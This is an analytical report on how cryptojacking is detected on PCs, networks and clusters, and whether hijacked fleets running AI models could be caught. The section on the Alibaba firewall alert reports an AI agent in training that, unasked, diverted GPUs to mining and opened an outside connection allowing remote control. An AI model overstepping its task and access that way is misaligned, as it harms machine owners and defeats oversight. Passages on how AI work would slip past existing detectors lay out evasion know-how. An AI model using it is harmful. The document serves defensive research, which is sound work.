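The simplest sign of mining is a processor that stays busy for hours. The operating system already measures processor use, so checking it takes almost no extra work. Choosing a threshold is hard because a low one produces false alarms for games, video editing and software updates, while a high one misses miners that use only part of the processor. Malware sometimes limits its load or disables monitoring, so a low reading doesn't prove that a machine is clean.

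Park and colleagues rebuilt a 2020 detector that flags any program using more than 10% of the processor. It caught between 64% and 81% of the mining samples, depending on the type of miner and the length of monitoring. They also rebuilt a 2023 detector trained on patterns of processor use. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 98% when miners used half or three quarters of the processor, but 33% when they used a quarter or less. Their own system, CryptoGuard, which monitors system calls instead of processor load, scored about 98% at every level. The comparison may have favoured CryptoGuard because the researchers reconstructed the competing detectors from published descriptions, but the 2023 detector's sharp drop at low load is what one would expect.

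Graphics chips matter more for AI, but there is less evidence about them. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* describes a prototype that reads the chip's activity through an Nvidia management tool. The paper tests it with three configurations of the XMRig miner on an ordinary Windows machine. It doesn't test live malware, which is usually run in a virtual machine for safety, because virtual machines have poor graphics performance. The experiment therefore shows what mining looks like on a graphics chip but can't give a detection rate for hijacked PCs. Games and 3D rendering also keep a graphics chip busy for hours, so heavy use alone doesn't show that a machine has been hijacked.

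### Counters inside the processor

Modern processors can count internal events, such as how often data was missing from the fast memory on the chip. Miners keep repeating the same mathematical operations, which produces a recognisable pattern in these counts however well the file is disguised. In 2021 Microsoft added to its security software a miner detector, developed by Intel, that uses this method. It runs its analysis on the graphics unit built into many Intel processors, so it takes little time from the main processor.

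Zhou, Gupta and colleagues at Boston University (2018) had cast doubt on such counters a few years earlier in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*. They ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs on ordinary machines. They tested each detector on programs left out of its training, which several earlier research groups had failed to do. The better detectors had average F1 scores of about 80%, and more than a fifth of their alarms were false. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag 264 programs in a standard installation of Windows 7. The researchers argued that counters can't reveal intent, because the processor does the same work whether a criminal encrypts files for ransom or an owner encrypts them for privacy.

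Their objection applies less strongly to mining, because every miner has to perform the puzzle's calculations, while malware in general has no common computation for a counter to detect. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) also wrote that many later researchers had avoided the flaws they identified. Counters still can't show whether the owner allowed the mining, so Microsoft combines them with evidence of tampering.

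Intel has a commercial interest in this technology. Its announcement quoted an industry analyst who described the goal as lower infection rates than on computers with AMD, Apple or other ARM-based processors. Engineers Garage's *Intel and Microsoft collaborate to end cryptojacking* put the number of suitable PCs at nearly a billion, apparently repeating Intel's figure. According to Microsoft, the miner detector works on Intel Core processors from about 2015 onward and is on by default wherever Defender is running. It doesn't support Windows Server or Intel's Xeon processors, which power many servers and workstations.

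### Whether the owner would notice

An owner may notice heat, fan noise or a slow machine without any security software. *Measuring and Understanding User Comfort With Resource Borrowing*, a 2004 study by Gupta, Lin and Dinda at Northwestern University, measured how much slowness people tolerate. The 33 participants, mostly engineering students, typed a document, drew a presentation, browsed the web and played the shooting game Quake III while a background program took a growing share of the processor, memory or disk. They pressed a key when the slowness bothered them.

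When a test program took about 35% of an otherwise free processor, it bothered fewer than 5% of the people tested. In almost 80% of the memory tests, nobody complained even when the program took nearly all the memory. The task made a large difference. People who were typing hardly noticed several busy programs competing with theirs, while some Quake players objected when the program took less than a fifth of the processor. But players also complained in about 30% of the control runs, in which the program took nothing. People who often experience slowness for no apparent reason are unlikely to treat it as evidence of an intruder.

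The participants knew that something was running in the background, and each test lasted two minutes. A real owner gets no warning but may have months to notice. The PCs are also long obsolete, with 512 MB of memory, less than the weights of one small language model take up. The broad result probably still holds, because a modern PC has several processor cores and can run other work on one of them with little effect on the rest. The study didn't measure heat or noise, which would matter more if the AI ran only when nobody was using the PC, though an owner asleep in another room wouldn't notice those either.

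### Which machines have any software to look with

Detection rates apply only to machines that run the detector. The table describes the usual situation for each class of device, but there are many exceptions and few reliable percentages.

| Device | Usual monitoring | Who receives an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Managed business PC | Antivirus and behaviour monitoring, reporting to a central system | The company's security staff, or a firm they hire |
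| Home PC with Windows | Microsoft Defender or another antivirus; the counter-based miner detector if the processor is a suitable Intel model | The owner |
| Server | Varies from full monitoring to none | An administrator, if anyone has set up alerts |
| Home router | None, as a rule | Nobody |
| TV box or camera | None, as a rule | Nobody |

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 machines is mining, and 4,000 of them run security software that catches 95% of miners. The software finds 3,800 machines, or 38% of the fleet, and the operator keeps the other 6,200. Raising the detection rate to 99% would catch another 160 machines, while installing the original software on 2,000 more would catch another 1,900. Better detectors for PCs can therefore do very little against fleets made up mostly of routers and TV boxes.

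The 38% is also an average that few individual fleets would match. A 95% detection rate usually means that the software recognises 95 out of 100 different samples. If every machine in the fleet runs the same program, the software will tend to recognise it on all 4,000 protected machines or on none. On this simple view, it finds 40% of the fleet in 19 cases out of 20 and misses the whole fleet in the other. An unfamiliar AI program might well be missed at first, but that could change quickly, because once an analyst has examined one copy, the vendor can send a new signature to every protected machine.

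Counting machines can also mislead about how much computing power defenders can reach. Suppose one operator controlled both the 2 million TV boxes and the 100,000 gaming PCs from the earlier estimates. The PCs would be less than 5% of the machines but would produce between 86% and 91% of the tokens. Most of the PCs would run some antivirus software, so a detector that worked on them could cut off most of the fleet's output even if every TV box stayed infected.

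Servers are an exception to this pattern because they are powerful but their protection is patchy. Park and colleagues point out that running antivirus software on every machine in a large cloud system is costly, and they mention WatchDog, a miner that went undetected for two years. Cloud operators can also detect hijacked servers in other ways, including from the customer's bill.

### From miners to AI models

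AI work lacks the payment account, the pool and the Stratum traffic that reveal miners. It also doesn't solve a cryptocurrency's puzzle, which makes it much harder to detect with counters. Hardly any program other than a miner does the puzzle's calculations, whereas the multiplications that make up most of a language model's work are also common in graphics and scientific software. According to Microsoft, Intel's detector measures the main processor, but a model on a gaming PC does most of its work on the graphics card. A TV box would probably run the model on its main processor, but TV boxes don't run Defender.

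However, AI work has one sign that mining lacks, which is a large weights file. A miner is a small program, while the weights for the gaming PC in the earlier table of traces take up 5 to 7 GB. Common formats for these files begin with identifying information, so a scanner can recognise an ordinary weights file without reading all of it. Defenders can also write signatures for the popular free programs that run models, much as they did for CPUminer and XMRig. Like earlier criminals, a fleet's operator would have reason to reuse free software because it already works.

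But a signature for such software would flag lawful users, as one for XMRig does, and in larger numbers. Many people run language models on their own PCs, and some ordinary applications install a model without drawing much attention to it. Suppose 2% of PCs run a model lawfully and one in 10,000 belongs to a hijacked fleet, or about 100,000 PCs in a billion. A detector that recognised every model perfectly would then flag 200 lawful users for each hijacked machine.

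The other traces are even less specific. A model may hold 6 to 8 GB of memory for hours, but so may a game left open. A graphics chip busy at night could be rendering a film. If the operator splits one model over fifteen TV boxes, each box works for at most 7% of the time on average, which would be below the older detector's 10% threshold even if someone had installed it there. Chakravorty and Elsayed note that miners imitate lawful heavy work such as training AI models, so developers have to train machine-learning detectors not to flag that work. A detector trained this way may well miss AI work on a hijacked machine too.

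Knowing whether anyone with authority over the machine installed the model would settle most cases. In a company with a list of approved software, security staff can check, and an unapproved model would deserve attention even if an employee had installed it. Home users have no such list, but they usually know whether they have set up an AI program. Their security software could alert them that a program had used the graphics chip to run a language model for four hours last night, and ask whether they had installed it. Many would dismiss the message, but someone running models on 100,000 hijacked PCs would need a great many owners to overlook it.

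## Recognising the traffic on company and provider networks

Routers and TV boxes rarely run security software, but all their internet traffic crosses equipment that belongs to somebody else. A company can watch the gateway where its network meets the internet, and an internet provider can watch the lines of a million customers at once. Neither has to install anything on the machines it watches, but both have to infer what a machine is doing from the messages it exchanges with other machines. This works well for mining, because a miner has to stay in contact with a pool for as long as it earns money.

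### From a list of pools to a probe

The simplest check compares the address of every outgoing connection with a list of known mining pools. It needs very few resources, but the list is never complete, since anyone can set up a pool and pools change their addresses. It also produces false alarms because one address may host several unrelated services, as Koumar, Plný and Čejka point out in *Enhancing DeCrypto*.

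A more thorough check, called packet inspection, is to read the content of the traffic. Unencrypted Stratum messages contain names such as "mining.submit", which a short text pattern will find. In 2019 Zayuelas i Muñoz, Suárez-Varela and Barlet-Ros, in *Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements*, applied two such patterns, one for each direction, to traffic from a large university campus and found 14 mining connections among 1,795,408. Harmless connections hardly ever contain these names, so a match is good evidence of mining. But reading all the traffic takes a lot of computing power, and Koumar and colleagues consider it impossible on a provider's high-speed lines. Inspection also fails when the miner encrypts its connection, which most pools now allow.

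Flow records remain useful in that case, because encryption hides what a message contains but has little effect on its timing or on the pattern of sizes. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a job from the pool takes up 302 bytes, a result from the miner 217 and the pool's confirmation 105. Each side acknowledges what it receives with a 66-byte packet. One job may lead to several results, and the pattern can repeat for hours.

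A flow record contains only packet and byte totals, so a detector that relies on it has to reconstruct the packet sizes. XMR-Ray, a detector for Monero mining from 2021, does this by trying combinations. Suppose one record shows 12 packets and 1,547 bytes leaving a home computer, and the next shows 17 packets and 2,330 bytes. With the sizes above, five results and seven acknowledgements match the first totals exactly, and eight results and nine acknowledgements match the second. Other sizes might fit either record alone. But if the same sizes fit record after record, the connection is probably Stratum, because no single set of sizes keeps fitting ordinary traffic.

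The XMR-Ray detector was trained only on traffic its developers generated by mining in 25 public pools for about six months, so a company can use it without first recording its employees' ordinary traffic. In the main test, it flagged 98.94% of half-hour stretches of mining and 0.05% of harmless ones. When the training data came from only ten of the pools, it still flagged 96% of the mining in the other fifteen. It also recognised 98% of the encrypted mining in a first test, although the training data contained none. The harmless traffic that most resembled mining came from internet telephony and from programs that contact a server at regular intervals.

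A classifier of this kind can only flag a server as a suspected mining pool. To check, the defender's computer can send the server the message a new miner sends when it first connects. A pool replies with a job or an error message in Stratum's format, and hardly any other server would. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this method, called active probing, on 149 mining pool addresses and got replies from 147. The other two belonged to browser mining services, which apparently reply only to registered customers.

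Of the 149 addresses, 124 belonged to public pools, whose operators want new miners. The researchers had also set up the private pools in the test themselves, with default settings, so criminals' servers may reply less often. A server that doesn't reply may therefore still be a pool, although a reply is strong evidence that it is one.

### Ten months on a campus network

MineShark had the longest live trial of these systems. Xi and colleagues ran it at the gateway of their campus at Zhejiang University from March to December 2023. The 10-gigabit-per-second line carried 7 gigabits per second on average, with about 3.2 million connections open at once. A single server with one consumer graphics card analysed all but 0.2% of the traffic.

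MineShark arranges the sizes of every fifty packets in a connection, and the intervals between them, in a small table that preserves their order. A neural network then scores how closely the table resembles mining. If the score is high enough, the system scans up to twenty of the following packets for Stratum's vocabulary, which immediately confirms any unencrypted mining. This limit keeps the scanning within the gateway's capacity, which would not be enough to read every packet.

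The neural network could raise hundreds of thousands of alarms a day, most of them false. MineShark removes many of the false alarms by looking at all the suspicious connections to the same server. It treats the server as harmless if more than 90% of those connections resembled mining in only one table. It ranks the remaining servers by the length of the connections, their resemblance to mining and the number of campus machines that contacted the server within two hours. It then probes up to about a hundred addresses a day. The system automatically removed over 99.3% of false alarms, leaving about a hundred suspicious addresses a day for further checks.

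In ten months, MineShark found 105 mining pool addresses before the commercial security systems on the same network blocked them. The commercial systems took an average of 5 more days to block a pool with unencrypted traffic and 19 more to block one with encrypted traffic. They never blocked 13 of the addresses, one of which remained active for 98 days. Public information would also have helped little, since VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts on files and addresses, had linked only 28% of the addresses to mining before MineShark found them.

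The delays show that mining can continue for days or weeks on a network that has several commercial systems. The results do not show that MineShark finds more miners than those systems do. Once a commercial system had blocked an address, campus machines could no longer connect to it, and MineShark had no traffic to analyse. MineShark could therefore only find addresses that the commercial systems had not yet blocked, and Xi and colleagues could not count how many of the blocked ones it would have missed.

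The trial also can't show what share of the mining MineShark detected, because nobody knew how much mining the campus traffic contained. Xi and colleagues confirmed mining mainly by finding Stratum terms in the traffic or by getting a reply to a probe.

### How laboratory scores hold up

Feng, Li and Sisodia (2022), in *CJ-Sniffer*, reported over 99% accuracy for a detector that relies on the intervals between packets. When Xi and colleagues tested it on a different traffic dataset, it found 84% of the mining, and 79% of its alarms were correct. They also tested the smart-home detector of Tekiner and colleagues on samples of campus traffic, and it raised an alarm on more than 30% of them. Xi and colleagues had an interest in showing that competing systems do badly, but their own system, MineShark, lost accuracy too. It detected 98.9% of mining in the laboratory, 82.3% when they added mining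 from the campus to the test, and 93.3% after they trained it on more of that traffic.

False alarms were just as hard to predict. In July 2023 the researchers updated MineShark to a version that had raised false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless traffic in the laboratory. On the live network, the share of traffic it flagged rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. The update was still worthwhile, because the number of mining addresses MineShark discovered tripled.

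CryptoCatch's results depend even more on the traffic used to test it. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 on a collection with roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic. Shi and colleagues then recorded 28,074 encrypted connections on a campus over six hours. They knew the addresses of all the mining pools involved, so they could identify the 150 connections that were mining. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of these and wrongly flagged 3.85% of the others, or about 1,075. As a result, 89% of its alarms were false, and its F1 score was about 0.19.

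Probing removed all of those false alarms and kept all 132 correct ones. This is better evidence for the method than the paper's headline claim that probing cut false positives from around 30% to below 5%, because the researchers did not measure the 30%, which they describe as an industry average. Probing also can't find connections that the classifier misses, so the other 18 mining connections went undetected.

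The campus study by Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues shows the same problem with flow records. One of their classifiers found 99.5% of the mining, but only 0.37% of its alarms were correct. Another found no mining and was still 99.66% accurate. The best, a decision tree, found 96% of the mining, and 98% of its alarms were correct. However, the researchers had added 677 mining connections to the 14 from the campus. With only the original 14, the decision tree would have found about 13 and raised roughly as many false alarms.

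DeCrypto, a detector that runs on the Czech national research network, combines several weak signs of mining, including revealing words in the server's name. Koumar and colleagues added a test of whether a machine contacts the same service at regular intervals. With this test, DeCrypto missed 29,543 mining flows instead of 61,300. It detected 92.47% of all mining flows in the test data, and 99.99% of its alarms were correct. The data came from *CESNET-MINER22* (2022), recorded on the live national network, but 36% of the flows tested were mining, a far larger share than any provider would encounter.

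Only six of the 682,999 harmless flows in that test caused a false alarm. If a million households each produced 1,000 flows a day, the same rate would still cause almost 8,800 false alarms daily.

| System | Result in the laboratory or on labelled data | Result on a real network | How the researchers knew what was mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMR-Ray | 98.94% detected, 0.05% false alarms | 52 alarms in two weeks, 5 confirmed | They mined themselves; on the real network, they investigated each alarm |
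| MineShark, by Xi and colleagues | 98.9% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 105 pool addresses in ten months | They used known mining traffic; on the real network, they relied mainly on Stratum's vocabulary and probes |
| CryptoCatch, by Shi and colleagues | F1 score of 0.99 | 132 of 150 connections; 3.85% false alarms before probing, none after | They mined themselves or knew the pools' addresses |
| Decision tree, by Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues | 96% detected, 98% of alarms correct | No separate live trial | They inspected packets on the campus and added their own mining |
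| Extended DeCrypto, by Koumar and colleagues | 92.47% detected, 99.99% of alarms correct | No live counts for the extended version | They used labelled flows from the national network |

### One million subscribers

Suppose 100 of a provider's one million subscribers have a miner on their network. If XMR-Ray's rates applied once to each subscriber, it would find about 99 of them. It would also flag 0.05% of the remaining 999,900, or about 500 households without a miner. About one alarm in six would be correct, so a provider that automatically quarantined every flagged customer would mostly disconnect the wrong people.

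But XMR-Ray's false-alarm rate applies to half-hour stretches of a single connection, not to subscribers, and a household may have many such stretches in a day. With ten per household, the same rate would produce 5,000 false alarms a day.

The developers reduced this problem by flagging a connection only if it looked like mining in most of the half-hour periods within three hours. They tried this version for two weeks at a university with around 100,000 machines. It examined 2.2 million long connections and flagged 52. The developers confirmed five as mining and counted the other 47, which they could not confirm, as false alarms. That is 3.4 false alarms a day, or about 34 a day on a network of a million machines. A provider with a million subscribers could see more, because a household usually has several devices.

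| How the rate applies to a million subscribers | Infected households found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, once per subscriber | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| 0.05%, for ten half-hour stretches per subscriber in one day | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| University trial, one day | At most 99 | 34 | At most 74% |
| University trial, 30 days | At most 99 | 1,020 | At most 9% |

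The last two rows give upper limits because the university trial, like MineShark's, could not measure how much mining the detector missed. They also show that the length of time matters, because the provider can discover each infected household only once, while false alarms arrive every day.

In practice, the provider would have fewer than 1,020 cases to investigate. Many false alarms come from the same popular services, which staff can ignore once they have recognised them as harmless. MineShark's list of harmless servers grew rapidly at first but levelled off after about five days. A probe can settle many of the remaining cases in a fraction of a second. Mining detection is therefore workable even though miners are rare, because defenders can check each suspicion with little effort.

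### The provider's field of view

The trials took place on networks that kept unusually complete records. XMR-Ray's developers counted every packet and note that companies with dedicated monitoring equipment usually do the same. Large providers often record only a sample of packets to save effort. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, a Monero miner and its pool exchanged about 41 packets a minute. A provider that recorded one packet in 1,000 would capture about one every 24 minutes, too few for any detector to reconstruct the sizes of Stratum's messages.

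Sampling matters much less for large files. Sending 5 GB of model weights takes more than three million packets of the usual maximum size, so the same provider would record over 3,000 of them and could estimate the size of the transfer quite well. Two homes that each held part of a split model would leave about 200 sampled packets a day in each direction, if they worked at the speed of Anthropic's TV boxes. Those packets would show that the homes were in contact all day, but not that they exchanged a message every 2.6 seconds.

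Shared addresses make it harder to identify the machine responsible. The devices in a house normally share one internet address through the home router, so the provider can tell which household sent something but not whether it came from a laptop or a TV box. Some providers also put many households behind one address. They can trace a connection to the right household if they keep records of who was using the address at that moment, but an outside investigator can't. MineShark recorded connections only after the campus network had translated its internal addresses, so it could identify the pool, but someone else had to find the computer.

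Encryption removes further clues, though an encrypted connection may still reveal the server's name or its certificate, the document that proves the server's identity. Of the pools with encrypted traffic that Xi and colleagues found, 69% used a version of the encryption protocol that also hides the certificate. Half of the pools that offered an older version had no suspicious words in the names on their certificates.

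A provider can't see traffic that stays on a local network. If fifteen TV boxes in one house or hotel ran a model together, the data they constantly exchanged would pass only through the local router. The provider would see only the weights arriving and any instructions and results that entered or left the building.

### AI work without a pool

Because AI work needs neither a pool nor Stratum, lists of pools and searches for Stratum's vocabulary would miss it. XMR-Ray's developers acknowledge that their detector would become ineffective if pools switched to a new protocol. AI traffic would differ even more, because it doesn't follow mining's cycle of jobs and results. The detector is trained only on mining, which makes it easy to install in a new network but also means that it groups AI work with all other traffic that isn't mining.

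Probing could even remove a useful alarm. A split model sends small messages of constant size at regular intervals, so a mining classifier might flag its traffic by accident. CryptoCatch would then probe the other machine, receive no reply in Stratum's format and discard the alarm as false. MineShark might keep the address on its ranked list, where a person could still investigate it. Defenders could write a new probe for the common programs that serve AI models, but most home routers would block it because they reject connections that no device inside has requested.

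#### Contact with a command server

A hijacked gaming PC that already has the model's weights produces so little traffic that its messages to a command server would be lost among those of phones, thermostats and other devices that regularly contact their manufacturers. A provider could pick them out if it knew the server's address, which investigators often obtain by analysing an infected machine. The provider can then search its flow records for other customers who contacted the same server. This would work for an AI fleet as well as for any other botnet, but someone would have to find the first machine another way.

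Finding an unknown command server is harder, and MineShark's ranking might hinder the search. It prioritises servers that few machines contact at the same time, because no more than two campus machines ever mined in the same pool at once, whereas over 80% of harmless servers had more simultaneous visitors. That is sensible on a campus with a few miners, but on a provider's network, thousands of hijacked machines might contact one command server, making it look like a popular service. A provider would instead need to look for servers that many households contact but that belong to no known company. This would not reveal a peer-to-peer fleet, because its machines contact many different homes.

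#### Transfers of weights

A provider can easily record the download of a model, but can't easily tell it apart from the films and games that households download. If 100 of a provider's million subscribers each received a 5 GB model on one day, those downloads would make up 500 GB of the 20 million GB the network carried, assuming an average of 20 GB per subscriber. The source of the file might not help either, since hobbyists lawfully download models from the same public sites.

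Uploads are rarer, and their destination can make them more suspicious. Sending 5 GB at 20 megabits a second takes about 33 minutes. Online backups and security cameras also upload a lot, but usually to a company's data center, while a model spreading between homes goes to another household. But file-sharing programs and some software update systems also copy files between customers' computers.

Suppose that one subscriber in 1,000 lawfully sends 5 GB or more to another home on a given day, making 1,000 such transfers. If each of the 100 infected machines passes on its model once every ten days, the fleet adds ten more. An alarm for every large transfer between homes would be correct about 1% of the time. That is a lower rate than in the first base-rate calculation for mining, and there would be no probe to distinguish the infected machines from the lawful senders.

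A sequence of transfers would be more informative than any single one. In a spreading fleet, a home receives a file of a certain size, sends about the same amount to another home, and that home soon does the same. Flow records contain the addresses, times and sizes needed to search for such chains. People who share a popular film may produce similar chains, although file-sharing programs usually fetch pieces from many sources at once. A provider also sees only the transfers that touch its own network. If it serves 5% of all households and the fleet spreads at random, it would see at least one end of about 10% of the transfers but both ends of only 0.25%, so its records would be missing links in most chains.

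#### Steady traffic between homes

In the TV-box example, a split model that writes one text at a time sends about 270 MB a day from each box to the next. That averages 25 kilobits a second, less than an ordinary internet phone call and far less than video. The traffic would stand out because it never stops, and two TV boxes in different cities have no obvious reason to stay in contact for weeks. Phone calls end, and streaming video comes from a company's servers. A security camera may transmit all day, but normally to its manufacturer.

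DeCrypto's test for regular repetition looks like the easiest mining-detection method to adapt, because it first checks whether any pattern repeats and only then whether the pattern resembles mining. But Koumar and colleagues trained the second step on miners, so adapting it would mean retraining it with examples of AI traffic. More importantly, the retraining would need recordings from ordinary homes, because many harmless devices also send messages at fixed intervals.

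Distributed training would be much easier to notice. In the earlier example without compression, each PC sends 30 GB a day, which would take more than three hours at an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. The first backup of a large photo collection can send as much each day, but it ends after a few days. Training could continue for months, with many homes uploading at the same moments. Automatic backups may also start together, for example at midnight, but they would rarely do so every hour and a half.

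#### Missing tests

None of the groups that built these mining detectors tested them on a fleet running AI, and the main live trials took place at universities and on a research network. Those networks carry video and large downloads too, but the published results don't show how often the detectors would mistake household backups, game updates or file sharing for AI work. Anthropic's researchers expect that providers could detect such a fleet, which is plausible, but no measured detection or false-alarm rates support it.

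Researchers could measure both without hijacking any machines. XMR-Ray's developers inserted flow records of their own mining into a month of traffic from a large company. Similarly, volunteers could run small models and pass them between their homes, and a provider could add flow records of that traffic, sampled at its normal rate, to those of its other customers. The provider would then know which connections belonged to the experiment and could count how many innocent customers a detector flagged for each experimental connection it found.

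## Hijacked servers and GPU clusters

By the earlier estimate, ten GPU servers could match the output of two million TV boxes, so a fleet's operator might gain more from one badly protected AI company than from a city of households. The owners of such servers also have more reason to watch them because the hardware is expensive, and someone on the staff normally looks after it. In some of the known cases, though, someone other than the owner noticed the hijacking.

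### Supercomputers in 2020

In May 2020 several European computing centers shut users out of their supercomputers after break-ins. The affected machines included ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer, and others in Germany and Switzerland. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a federation of academic computing centers, warned that intruders were moving between sites with stolen logins and mining Monero, in at least one case only at night. The team described two incidents but did not establish whether they were connected, so some of the centers that closed may not have hosted a miner. The public notices gave few details about how long the mining had lasted or how it was detected.

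Supercomputers normally run near full capacity, so a heavy load would not have looked unusual. Each job runs under a user's account and uses up that user's allotment of computing time. An intruder with a stolen login can therefore pass for a researcher, at least until the account's owner notices that the allotment has shrunk.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Ray is free software that divides AI work among many machines. Its developers intend it for closed networks, so anyone who can reach a cluster can give it a job without logging in. But many users leave their clusters open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that criminals were using such clusters for mining and data theft, a campaign it named ShadowRay. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, by different people, which the company found in early November 2025. The researchers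 think it could have begun about fourteen months earlier, in September 2024.

The intruders mainly took processor time. In one cluster of more than a thousand machines, they ran the processors at full load on about 60% of the cluster. Oligo estimated that renting that cluster would cost more than $3 million a year, or about 34 cents per machine per hour. A single A100 rents for $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines probably had no AI chips. Other hijacked clusters did have A100s. On one of them, a miner used 23.9 GB of graphics memory, which would have been enough for the Gemma model that needed fifteen TV boxes.

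Lumelsky and Elbaz also count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes decoys that security researchers set up to attract intruders, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, so the count doesn't measure the size of the botnet.

Oligo's researchers found the campaign from outside the hijacked clusters. They had noticed that some Oligo customers used Ray and, although the intruders had not touched those customers, began to look at exposed clusters elsewhere. The job history on the clusters' control pages still contained the intruders' commands and the error messages they had received. One connection to an outside server had been open for 22 hours. The clusters' owners could have read all this by opening the same pages.

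An owner who looked only at the load could easily have missed the miner. On the cluster with A100s, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as 0% busy while the miner was using them. Some of the malware was also set to use at most 60% of the available processors. In other clusters, though, the intruders ran processors at 99% or more and shut down other programs to make room, including rival gangs' miners and the owners' own work. But AI jobs also crash for innocent reasons, so an engineer who finds a crashed job may well look for a bug first. A virus scan might also have missed the miner, since only 28 of the 65 scanners on VirusTotal recognised the one that Oligo submitted.

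The intruders kept their malware in a public repository on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and the hijacked machines checked it for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the repository on November 5 after Oligo reported it. Five days later, the intruders opened another on GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked their account on November 17, but the intruders had a new one within two hours. The campaign was still running when Oligo published its findings the next day.

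Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the campaign as AI attacking AI because the malware's comments and structure look like the work of a language model. They do not report that anyone ran a model on the hijacked machines. The intruders held hardware designed for AI, possibly for more than a year, and used it mostly for mining. One likely reason is that a mining pool pays immediately for any amount of work, while someone selling AI computation has to find customers.

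If criminals did want to run models on a hijacked AI cluster, they might not have to transfer weights to it, which would be conspicuous. Oligo found companies' own models on some of the machines, and one server gave access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and data. An intruder could run a model that was already there, and a scan for unfamiliar weights files would miss it.

### A firewall alert at Alibaba

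The paper *Let It Flow* (2025) describes firewall alerts that no intruder caused. Researchers were using reinforcement learning on Alibaba Cloud servers to train ROME, a model that writes and runs programs, when the company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers. The violations included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

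At first the researchers suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always occurred when the AI agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the programs responsible, though they were not part of any task it had been given. It had diverted GPUs to mining and, in the most striking case, opened a connection to an outside address through which someone could have controlled the server remotely.

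The researchers do not report how many GPUs the agent diverted, for how long, or whether the mining earned anything. They interpret the behavior as a side effect of the training, but outsiders can't easily test that explanation because their account summarises the logs without reproducing them. The evidence about detection is firmer. The researchers write that their first sign of trouble came from the firewall rather than the training curves, the graphs engineers use to track a model's progress.

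If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second AI model and kept the results on the server, the firewall would have had no mining traffic to flag. The researchers also needed logs of when the agent used each tool to find the cause, and few owners of hijacked machines could compare firewall alerts with such logs.

### Stolen cloud accounts

When a company rents its servers, the cloud provider may also notice a hijacking. In 2021 Google reported that 86% of the compromised machines on its cloud platform were mining cryptocurrency, according to Digital Money Box's *Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining*. ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* reported that intruders had taken over some machines in as little as 30 minutes, and often within eight hours. Google's analysts concluded that the intruders were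 scanning its whole range of internet addresses, not choosing particular customers.

The 86% figure covers only compromises Google knew about, and miners are probably easier to find than quieter intruders. If Google found 90% of the machines with miners but only 30% of the other compromised machines, the true share of mining would be about 67%. The figure is also five years old. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), the chapter on cloud intrusion trends gives most prominence to stolen identities and data theft.

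Attackers still start mining quickly. *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, reports that in December 2025 several groups were installing miners within 48 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software. Victims usually take longer to discover an intrusion. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders of all kinds had gone unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases it handled in 2025, up from 11 in the previous period. It attributes the increase largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working under false identities. The median covers only intruders who were found, and it may not apply to miners.

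Some thieves use a victim's cloud account to run AI models that the provider hosts, which security companies call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for this access and fraudulent bills that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. The thief can use a strong model without finding machines that can hold its weights. Nothing is installed on the victim's computers, and they show no extra load. The provider has a record of every request, but the requests look like a paying customer's.

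### Reports of botnets that already run AI

Criminals have stolen both AI hardware and access to AI models. There is much less evidence that anyone has combined hijacked machines into a fleet for AI work.

In June 2026 WebProNews reported that a "7777 botnet" was training AI models, and cited The Register, a technology news site. The Register article that it probably drew on, *Chinese agents caught rebuilding botnets and stirring pot AI datacenter debate* (Lyons, 2026), does not support the claim. It describes the revival of JDY, a botnet of more than 1,500 routers and other small devices that searches the internet for vulnerable systems. It also describes a separate propaganda campaign, with posts written using ChatGPT, about the electricity that AI data centers use. Someone may have conflated the two stories.

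The original research on JDY, Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, describes scanning software built for the simple processors in routers, but no AI training. The name 7777 belongs to a different botnet of home and small-office routers, which attackers used to guess passwords, according to MITRE's *Quad7 Activity*. Routers also have far too little memory for AI training. The WebProNews claim deserves no weight without better evidence.

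An advertisement for a botnet called Mycelium is harder to dismiss. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) reports that Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, found the post, which is about 1,700 words long. The seller claims that the software assigns AI work to infected machines according to what each can contribute. A machine with a stolen key to a commercial model would write the most important messages, such as those aimed at executives. A machine whose owner had already installed a language model would write bulk spam, and one with only an ordinary processor would do supporting work.

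The seller provided no code or demonstration. Flare searched other underground sources and found no other trace of the product, and Morag acknowledges that the advertisement may be fake. He still takes it seriously because other malware has already used nearly all of the techniques. That makes the product possible but is not evidence that it exists, and a seller who wanted to deceive buyers would also describe familiar techniques. Flare sells warnings about such offers, so it has some interest in treating this one as important.

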